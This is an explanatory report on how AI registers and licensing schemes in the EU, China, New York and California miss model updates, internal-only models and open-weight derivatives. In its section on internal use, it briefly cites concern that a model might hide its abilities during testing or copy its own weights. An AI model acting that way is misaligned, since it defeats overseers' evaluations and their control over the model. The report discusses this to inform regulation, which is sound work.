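# What AI registers and licences miss: model updates, internal use and open-weight models

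## What AI registers record

An AI register is an official list of AI developers, models, systems or services, which a public authority compiles from the registered parties' filings. Governments began creating these registers in the early 2020s, along with their first AI laws. By late 2026, China had published several hundred entries, New York State had opened a registration portal, and the European Union had written two schemes into law. Like registers of companies or medicines, AI registers give officials a place to look up who is responsible for a product or whom to contact when it causes harm.

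AI is hard to list in a register. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Most people use AI over the internet, as a hosted model that runs on a company's servers. The company can replace the weights overnight without changing the model's name, and users may not notice.

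Developers keep some models for real work by their own staff (internal deployment) and never release them to the public. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run this open-weight model. People can also turn it into a derivative model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), merging it with another model or compressing it.

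A filing describes a product at one moment, and all of this can happen afterwards. A visibility gap exists when it leads to a version or use of a model that the regulator's files don't show. The size of the gap depends first on what the register lists, and existing registers list different things.

### Registration, notification and licensing

Registration requires the least of a company. The company gives the authority some details and is added to a list, and nobody judges whether its product is safe. Notification is a duty to tell the authority about something specific, such as a model that has passed a size threshold, and the authority may keep that information private. A licence is permission that the company needs before it may sell or use the product. The authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or take it back, as happens with medicines.

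Registration and licensing can be hard to tell apart in real schemes. New York's requirement sounds like a licence, because a large developer may not even develop a frontier model without a current "disclosure statement". In substance it is registration, because officials have no legal ground to reject a complete and truthful statement from a company that has paid its share of the costs. China's scheme is called "filing" but works more like a licence, since the authorities examine a service before they accept it.

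The EU asks providers of the most powerful models only to notify it, and leaves enforcement for later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), since 2 August 2026 its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are considerable powers for a scheme without licences, but officials can use them only on models they know about.

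### Where the idea of a model registry came from

The early proposals were for lists of models. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued for one in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They worried that governments had no systematic view of the large models companies were building, and so had little basis for deciding which rules they needed. Under their proposal, developers of models above a certain size would tell the government, in confidence, how they had built them and what the models could do.

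McKernon and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal in more detail in *AI Model Registries*, drawing on registers in other industries. They treated the registry as a first step that would tell a government which models exist and who is responsible for them, so that it could then add safety standards, incident response or licensing. Both proposals assume that each entry is a model, but most of the registers that governments have since set up list something else.

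### New York lists developers

New York's scheme is part of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and applies to "large frontier developers". The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. (One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.) A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

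A company may therefore have to file before it releases anything, because starting the training run is enough. A young laboratory with a huge model but few customers does not have to file, however much it has raised from investors.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, lists what the filing must contain. The developer must first give its identity and every name under which it does business, then the addresses of its principal place of business and each office it has in New York.

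The longest item is ownership. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did so in the preceding five years. If the owner or parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, so a company with widely spread shares may have nobody to list. Last, the developer names a point of contact for government inquiries, plus a second and a third contact.

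The statutory list ends there, and none of its fields is for a model. A developer does not have to state how many frontier models it has, what they are called, which ones the public can use or when it last changed one. It could replace all of them and every answer on the form would still be correct.

The renewal rule does not fill this gap. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if there is "a material change to the information reported". A new model is not such a change, because the developer's statement did not list any models. A transfer of ownership of the frontier model also triggers renewal, even though the statement never listed that model.

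The statement must also contain whatever else the responsible office requires, and the office can make rules and consider further reporting duties, so it could ask for model names without new legislation. The RAISE Act also produces information about individual models outside the register. When a developer makes a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, available to others, it must publish a transparency report on its own website. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, and large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. An official who wants to know which models are on the market can piece the answer together from company websites. For models that a company keeps for its staff, large developers send the office confidential risk summaries.

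The portal opened on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) attributes these dates to the state's Department of Financial Services. A new body inside the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, runs the portal and the reporting of safety incidents. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

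The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) put fines of $1 million in its headline, but that figure comes from a different section, which lets the attorney general sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for instance when a large developer hides a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. That section also covers failure to "transmit" a required document, so a court might extend it to a missing disclosure statement. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters what action would follow a failure to register.

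### The EU takes notice of models and lists systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained core, from a system, which is a product that somebody builds around it, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. A software firm that sells the ranking tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it to hire is a deployer.

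For models, the duty to notify falls on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the models with the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the Commission is reviewing. New York's threshold is ten times as high. A training run on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about a month and New York's in nine or ten months.

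The European Commission's *Article 52* (2026) sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they will often know before the model meets the condition, and the Commission can learn of a model long before the public does. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the condition. In the same filing, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

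Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model itself if it learns that the provider should have notified it and did not. It can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers, through which it could also learn of unreported models. New York's section 1428 contains no similar power to designate models.

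The notifications are not public, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, with allowance for trade secrets. It is unclear whether the list has appeared. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a published list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of models.

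A few weeks later, after incidents with OpenAI's software agents, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German news site heise. Officials may lack this information or may be keeping it confidential, and outsiders cannot tell which. A published list would at least show which models the Commission counts.

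The EU's other scheme is a database of high-risk AI systems, meaning those for uses the Act singles out as sensitive, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must register itself and the system in the database. Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system also register their use of it. Most of the database will be open to the public, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only officials can see. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

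An entry lists the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the kind of data it uses, a short description of how it works, and whether it is still on the market and in which member states. It has no separate field for the general-purpose model the system is built on. Two hiring tools that run on the same model would look unrelated in the database unless their providers chose to mention the model.

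The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became part of the AI Act in the summer of 2026, changed the database's timetable more than its design. The main dispute was over providers who judge that their system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a sensitive area. The original Act required them to register that judgement. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but lawmakers kept it and simplified what providers have to enter. This preserves the only public record of companies that exempt themselves. Lawmakers also postponed the rules that decide which of these systems are high-risk from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty to register is postponed with them, so the database will contain little until then.

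### China lists public services

China's scheme is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from anyone who offers the public a generative AI service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Each filing covers a service. The Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

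To file, the provider must document its training data and safety measures and, under a 2024 technical standard, test the model's answers against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, largely on content that Chinese law forbids. An app that only calls a model that has already been filed can use a lighter procedure, registration with a provincial office. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and another 105 apps that had registered locally that year. Three months later, there were 346 filed services.

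Unlike the EU's high-risk database and New York's register, China's list names the model as well as the company. An app must also show its users which filed model it runs on and the filing number, so a regulator can trace the app to a model, at least by name. The name does not guarantee that the weights are still the ones the authorities examined.

### One model, four registers

The differences are easier to see with an example. Suppose that a company with an office in New York and revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It is 2028, so all four schemes apply, and the company offers Heron as a hosted chatbot in New York, the EU and China. (Hardly any real model is on offer in all three places.)

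The company was on New York's list long before release, because it had to file before it began training. It notified the Commission at about the same time. In China it had to complete its filing before it could open the service. The EU's high-risk database contains nothing about Heron until a software firm builds a hiring tool on it, and that entry is for the tool.

In the summer the company retrains Heron to write better code and releases the new weights under the old name. In the autumn it builds a stronger version and gives it only to its own engineers. The following year it publishes Heron's original weights, and within weeks people outside the company are running and modifying copies on their own machines.

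| Event | New York (developers) | EU notification (models) | EU high-risk database (systems) | China (public services) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as a hosted chatbot | No new entry; the company is already on the list | Already on file, probably since before training ended | No, until someone builds a high-risk system on it | Yes, before the service opens |
| Update under the same name | No | Only if the update counts as a new model | Only if it changes the registered details of a system, or amounts to a substantial modification | Only if the provider reports the change |
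| Stronger version for staff only | No; risk summaries go to the office separately | Possibly; how far the Act reaches models that stay inside a company is open to dispute | No, unless staff use it for a high-risk purpose such as hiring | No |
| Publication of the weights | No | The original model is on file; the copies are not | Only for high-risk systems that others build on it | Only for public services that others build on it |

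A substantial modification, in the table's second row, is a change large enough that the law requires a new assessment or disclosure. Each law sets its own threshold, and for a hosted model like Heron, the company is usually the first to judge whether an update meets it.

The bottom row depends on people Heron's developer may never have heard of. A firm in Lyon that builds an exam-marking tool on the published weights and sells it to schools must register the tool in the EU database, under the tool's own name. But if a fraudster runs another copy on a rented server to write scam messages, none of the four schemes will have an entry for it unless the fraudster files one.

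## What the laws require when a registered model changes

When Heron's developer retrained the model in the summer and kept its old name, nothing prompted a change to most of the four registers. Whether a regulator learns of such an update depends on how the law defines a significant change and who decides whether the update is one. The EU, California and New York all use some version of "substantial modification" and leave the company to judge first whether an update qualifies.

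After filing, a company can change a model, or the product around it, in at least six ways:

- It can retrain the model on newer data, which changes the weights.
- It can fine-tune the model, which also changes the weights but takes far less data and computing.
- It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- It can connect the model to new tools, so that a program that used to write text can now search the web, run code or send emails.
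- It can let the model use more computing on each question, which often gets better answers to hard problems out of the same weights.
- It can replace the underlying model altogether while the product keeps its name and appearance.

A new prompt, a new tool or more computing per question leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an inspector who compared only the weights would miss it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), adds changes to safeguards, such as a looser output filter, and shifts of responsibility, such as a vendor handing system monitoring over to its customer.

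### The EU test for high-risk systems

The EU's most detailed rule on changes covers high-risk AI systems, the products that belong in its database. The official text of the definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is one long sentence, and it is easier to follow as a series of questions:

1. Is the system already on the market or in service? Before that point, a change is ordinary development.
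2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the check before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight? If so, the change is not a substantial modification, even if users notice a large difference.
3. If the provider did not foresee it, does the change affect the system's compliance with those requirements?
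4. Or does it alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

An unforeseen change that affects a system's compliance or alters its purpose is a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* then requires the provider to carry out a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current customer. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, treats the modified product as a new system. A new system should also need a new entry in the database. However, EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, lets a manufacturer skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

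The hardest word to interpret in the test is "affect". The recital's examples are big changes, such as a new operating system or software architecture. But almost any retraining shifts a system's accuracy a little, and accuracy is one of the requirements. CERRE suggests that a change should count only if it significantly affects performance, bias or robustness, or if a new function brings new or greater risks. This is a sensible reading, but the test itself does not include the word "significantly".

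The exception for foreseen changes is at least as important, and Article 43 spells it out for systems that continue to learn after release. Suppose a credit-scoring system adjusts itself every week to new repayment data. If the provider set out these adjustments in the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation, they are not substantial modifications as long as they stay within the limits of that assessment.

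This resembles the change-control plans that medical regulators approve in advance, in which a maker lists the changes it may make later and how it will test them. But under Article 43, the providers of hiring tools and most other systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses assess their systems themselves, without approval from an independent body. The provider therefore draws up the list of foreseen changes and decides whether an update is on it. If the update is not on it and is substantial, the provider assesses the system again. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but avoids more reassessments later.

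Whether a change counts as significant matters more for products already on sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a hiring tool or similar system that is lawfully on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 stays exempt from them as long as its design does not change. A "significant change" to the design triggers all the high-risk duties at once. So a vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 has a strong reason to regard every later update as minor. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification.

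### A hiring tool and its variants

CERRE tests the definition on a hypothetical case. A retailer buys a tool that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed its use in ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used in training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates.

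These changes probably amount to a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated them. The tool is now intended for use on employees rather than outside applicants, and the new data and video feature may change how well it works and for whom. Because the retailer made the changes, it becomes the provider and must assess the modified system. The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor, whose own database entry would still describe the tool as it was originally sold.

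The paper then changes one feature of the case at a time. In one variant, the company still uses the tool for outside applicants, but now for every job it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, and the Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't distinguish between cashiers and accountants. But the vendor's assessment covered only a skills profile for entry-level retail work. CERRE regards this kind of expansion within one listed use as ambiguous.

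In another variant, HR periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. This is normal maintenance, using the same kind of data as before. The tool's performance may still shift between demographic groups, which a discrimination regulator would want to know. The answer probably depends on whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on how much the results could change.

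HR can also change who gets interviews without retraining the model or changing its code, by adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off in settings the vendor supplied. The vendor presumably expected customers to use these settings, but it may not have tested every combination.

In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model under the tool with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. If the vendor planned for such replacements in its first assessment, this might not count as a substantial modification either. The public database entry need not name the underlying model, so it could remain unchanged.

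CERRE leaves these variants open, and so does the Commission for now. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have come out by early December. Related work has been late too. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission missed a February deadline and released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

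CERRE proposes that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It also points to the Commission's draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a nearly identical definition. The draft's factors for assessing a software update include whether it opens new routes for attack and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An AI version would need different factors, since an update can make a hiring tool less fair without making it less secure.

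### An approved update that degrades other systems

CERRE's hospital example is harder to fix with better definitions. A hospital runs four AI systems from four vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation and is more cautious with patients whom A has rated high-risk.
- System C watches patients' vital signs on the ward afterwards. It sets off an alarm sooner for patients whom A rated high-risk, and later for low-risk patients, so that nurses get fewer false alarms.
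- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's output.

Each system has passed its own assessment. The vendor of system A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A change-control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

But the vendors of B and C validated their systems on A's old scores. Suppose the old version of A rated a 78-year-old patient high-risk and the new version correctly rates the same patient medium-risk. C now waits for a larger drop in blood pressure before it sounds the alarm. Its vendor may have tuned that threshold for healthier patients, so C may start to miss cases. D then receives a falsely reassuring signal and may help free the patient's bed too soon.

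If the regulator applied the EU test to each system in turn, it would find nothing to report. The vendor of A foresaw its change, and nobody changed B, C or D. Only the combination changed in a way that nobody had assessed, and no vendor has registered the combination. The example shows that every company in a chain could follow the rule on modifications while the risk to patients went up. It is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

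An ordinary general-purpose chat assistant has no high-risk assessment to compare a new version against. If its provider adds planning and access to outside tools, the assistant may start doing things that would count as high-risk in a purpose-built product, even though nobody decided to use it that way. CERRE concludes that the framework, which depends on comparison with an assessed baseline, does not fit such systems in the same way.

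It is also unclear when the Act starts to apply to an update. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they send some users of an existing service to a new version and compare the results. The Act exempts testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions". According to CERRE, a regulator could treat an A/B test either as research on the new version or as its deployment. If it counts as research, thousands of people may be using a version that the provider has not yet had to assess.

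### Updates to models with systemic risk

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission approved the Code in 2025, and companies can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories prepare a detailed model report when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the Code requires a provider to reassess the model when its capabilities change materially. The provider also decides what counts as a material change to its safety justification, its case that the risks are acceptable.

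This trigger can catch changes in risk that one based on the weights would miss. Suppose a provider argues in its report that a model is acceptably safe because it cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If new tools let the model carry out an attack without that help, the argument fails and the report needs an update, even though the weights are the same. But someone has to check whether the argument still holds. A provider that treats a model update as routine, and so doesn't repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities, may never learn that its argument has failed.

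The AI Office can at least request information from providers of general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for those who modify another developer's model, at one-third of a training-compute figure. But when a developer updates its own model, the main safeguard is its own judgement of which changes are material.

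### California and New York let developers write the criteria

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has no register of developers, but it requires the same kind of transparency report as New York's RAISE Act. The two laws treat modified models almost the same way. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Neither law sets a numerical threshold or lists the changes that would make a modification substantial.

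California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the framework must describe how the developer decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". DWT, an American law firm, finds the same duty in the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

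Publishing the criteria does constrain a company. It must follow its own framework, and in California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. However, a company that relaxes its criteria a week before releasing a model may not publish its reasons until about three weeks after the release.

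But a vague criterion is hard to violate. For example, two developers might release equally large updates. One has promised a new report whenever a model's score on a test of biological-weapons knowledge rises by five points, and the score has risen by six. The other has promised a new report after "a meaningful change in overall risk", and concludes that there was none. Only the first must publish, so the public would learn more about the more careful company, even though both may be complying with the law.

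Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, have even more discretion. They must publish the same transparency reports but not a framework, so they can decide case by case whether a change requires a new report, without disclosing how they decide.

Under both laws, a model becomes a frontier model when its training compute, including later fine-tuning, exceeds 10^26 FLOP. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model qualifies. Neither law sets a second threshold for further training. The total also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, so a company can increase that tenfold without adding to the total.

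New York can tighten its rule more easily than California, because its Department of Financial Services could use its rule-making power to define substantial modifications. California's agency has no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature, but the terms Gluck lists for its review are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which leaves out substantial modification.

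### How small changes add up

Any rule that applies only to large changes needs to specify what a new version is compared with. Suppose that the alarm system on the hospital ward misses 5.0% of deteriorating patients when its vendor registers it, and that the vendor must report any rise of one percentage point or more. (The laws above contain no such figure.) The vendor then releases six updates, and each adds 0.4 points to the miss rate.

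| Version | Miss rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| As registered | 5.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Update 2 | 5.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Update 3 | 6.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Update 4 | 6.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Update 5 | 7.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Update 6 | 7.4% | 0.4 | 2.4 |

If the vendor compares each version with the one before, it never has to report anything. After six updates, the system misses 740 of every 10,000 patients who deteriorate instead of 500, and the register still shows the original figure. Sixty such updates would also go unreported, so there is no limit on how far the system can decline. The vendor would have to report the third update if it compared each version with the registered one.

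The vendor could honestly record "no measurable change" six times. If it tests each version on 1,000 new cases, chance alone will typically shift the difference between two results by about one percentage point, which is enough to hide a true rise of 0.4 points. The full rise of 2.4 points is more than twice this chance variation, so a comparison with the registered version would have a reasonable chance of revealing it.

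The EU definition is ambiguous about which version of a system a change should be measured against. It refers to the changes the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, which favours the registered version as the baseline. But it uses the singular, "a change", whereas the European Parliament's negotiating text, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces, covered "a modification or a series of modifications". A provider could argue that lawmakers deliberately dropped the reference to a series. A regulator could answer that whether the system meets the accuracy requirement after the sixth update doesn't depend on how many steps it took to get there. The regulator seems to have the better argument if the system has fallen below a requirement, but that argument is weaker if the system has become much worse and still passes.

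CERRE proposes a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification, but says the Commission should weigh this against the extra burden on companies. In California and New York, each large developer's framework could specify the baseline, but Gluck and DWT mention no rule requiring it to.

### The case for leaving the judgement to developers

There are good reasons to give companies some latitude. Developers update their software constantly, and most updates are harmless or make it better. CERRE warns that a very broad definition of the changes that trigger new compliance work would discourage companies from improving their systems. A vendor that finds its hiring tool ranking women too low should be able to correct it that week, without waiting for paperwork. The developer also knows the model best, and any list of reportable changes that officials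 write today may miss new kinds of change that developers invent next year.

Regulators can also review only so many reports. An office with 400 registered systems, each updated once a week, would receive 20,800 reports a year if it required one for every update. Its staff would have little chance of finding the few that mattered.

CERRE is mainly concerned about the costs to companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE says that its research is independent. The argument about costs is reasonable in any case, but it supports requiring fewer reports more than it supports letting each company choose its own criteria. If the registered figure in the ward alarm example were reset after each report, the vendor would report only the third and sixth of the six updates, and the regulator's figure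 would never be more than a point behind.

A fixed threshold will not catch every important change. If the vendor lets the alarm system page doctors or change a drip by itself, the miss rate may stay the same even though the risk is very different. Someone has to judge such changes, and the developer will usually know about them first. But the developer also bears the regulatory burden if it judges a change to be substantial. Officials could correct for this by reviewing a sample of the updates that developers judged minor, but in California and New York developers do not have to publish transparency reports about those updates, so officials may not know that they exist.

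## What the laws require for models used only inside a company

Product laws usually start to apply when a product reaches the market. The stronger version of Heron was used only by its developer's own engineers and never reached the market. Whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model depends on several linked definitions that are still untested. The laws of California and New York clearly cover internal use but require little detail about it. A bill in the US Congress would let officials demand almost everything, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

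### How internal use differs from public release

An AI company's newest model is usually not yet available to the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary last updated in May 2026, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

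Companies also set up internal models differently. A public chatbot has filters and is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, for example to measure how much a model could help someone with dangerous biology. Internal models can also access more of the company's systems. Kwon and Casper mention reading private code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and using other AI systems. An outside customer's chatbot can't do any of these things on the company's servers.

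Mistakes and sabotage can therefore spread further. If an internal model helps to write the training data or tests for its successor, its flaws may carry over into a product that millions of people use. In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues worry that a model might misbehave on its own initiative, for instance by hiding its abilities during a test or copying its own weights. They also worry that an employee might misuse it, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government.

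When a public model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers investigate and competitors point it out. When an internal model misbehaves, only the staff can report it. But the company knows who its users are, can log what they do and can switch the model off. So internal use isn't always riskier than release, though it is much harder to see from outside.

### Four frameworks and three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks from 2025 treat internal use: the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use at all. Assessments describe a model at one moment, although internal models keep changing. Regulators also lack information, because almost everything they know about internal models comes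 from the companies.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When does the company reassess? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if staff in the EU use a system built on the model | When it judges that a change has undermined its case for safety | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; possibly a full model report |
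| California's SB 53 | Yes | On its own criteria, with a yearly review of its framework | Confidential summaries, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and the company's registration |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Partly; the main sanction applies only to release | Mainly before release | Code, training data and weights, if they ask |

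The second gap is that updates are even harder to regulate when a model is used only inside a company. Internal models have no public launch date to refer to, and no outside customers who need them to stay stable because they build products on them. A team can retrain a model on the company's own code in January, connect it to other models in February and split it into five variants for five departments in March. According to Kwon and Casper, a model may pass from experiment to daily work without a single moment that counts as deployment. It is then unclear when a company must comply with a rule that requires an assessment before deployment.

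### Own use under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to providers that put AI *systems* into service in the EU, and to providers that place systems or general-purpose *models* on the EU market. Most of the legal uncertainty arises because the first part doesn't mention models.

Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act defines "putting into service" an AI system as supplying it for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding assistant seems to fit this definition. The Act doesn't define "supply", but Pistillo reads it as making something available, which is its meaning in other EU product laws. The Act's definition of an AI system also doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company.

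The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, however, apply to models, and only once a provider has placed them on the market. Under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs software, tools and permissions around it to write code or run experiments, and these make it part of a system. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo's analysis, conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in real use.

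Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Kwon and Casper do not discuss and Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would probably qualify, but one that writes most of the code for a product the company sells probably would not. A model that helps researchers design next year's model is harder to classify, since no customer depends on it yet.

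The developers of the largest models probably cannot rely on this exception. Under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. But a recital can only help interpret the Act's articles, not override them, so a company could argue that the obligations don't apply until a model is actually placed on the market.

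Pistillo also considers reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading, since their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". But "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would then mean almost the same thing, and lawmakers presumably used two phrases for a reason. Pistillo finds the argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive.

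### The EU's exclusions for research

Even if a company's own use counts, the company might argue that one of the Act's two research exclusions covers its internal model. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a provider specifically develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A general model that the legal department also uses would not qualify, because research is not its only purpose.

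It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only does AI research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the system is in service, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure would be scientific research, and using a model to make the company's next training run cheaper would be product-oriented research.

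The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific instrument. The EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A discovery about how models learn can end up in a commercial product a year later. Article 2(6) leaves another opening because it refers to systems "or" models. A company might build a special research system around its general model and claim the exclusion for the system alone.

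Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, this exclusion ends on the day internal use begins, which may be hard to identify. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic explained that it had deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". The first engineer to try a snapshot is probably testing it, but it is hard to call the use a test once a thousand engineers rely on the snapshot for their daily work. The Act does not specify when testing ends between those two points.

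Whether the Act applies also depends on where people use the model and its output. If only engineers in New York use the stronger version of Heron, that isn't own use "in the Union". But the Act covers providers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it, so it might apply if the New York team sends the model's research results to colleagues in Dublin. A company could avoid the question by keeping both the model and its results out of the EU.

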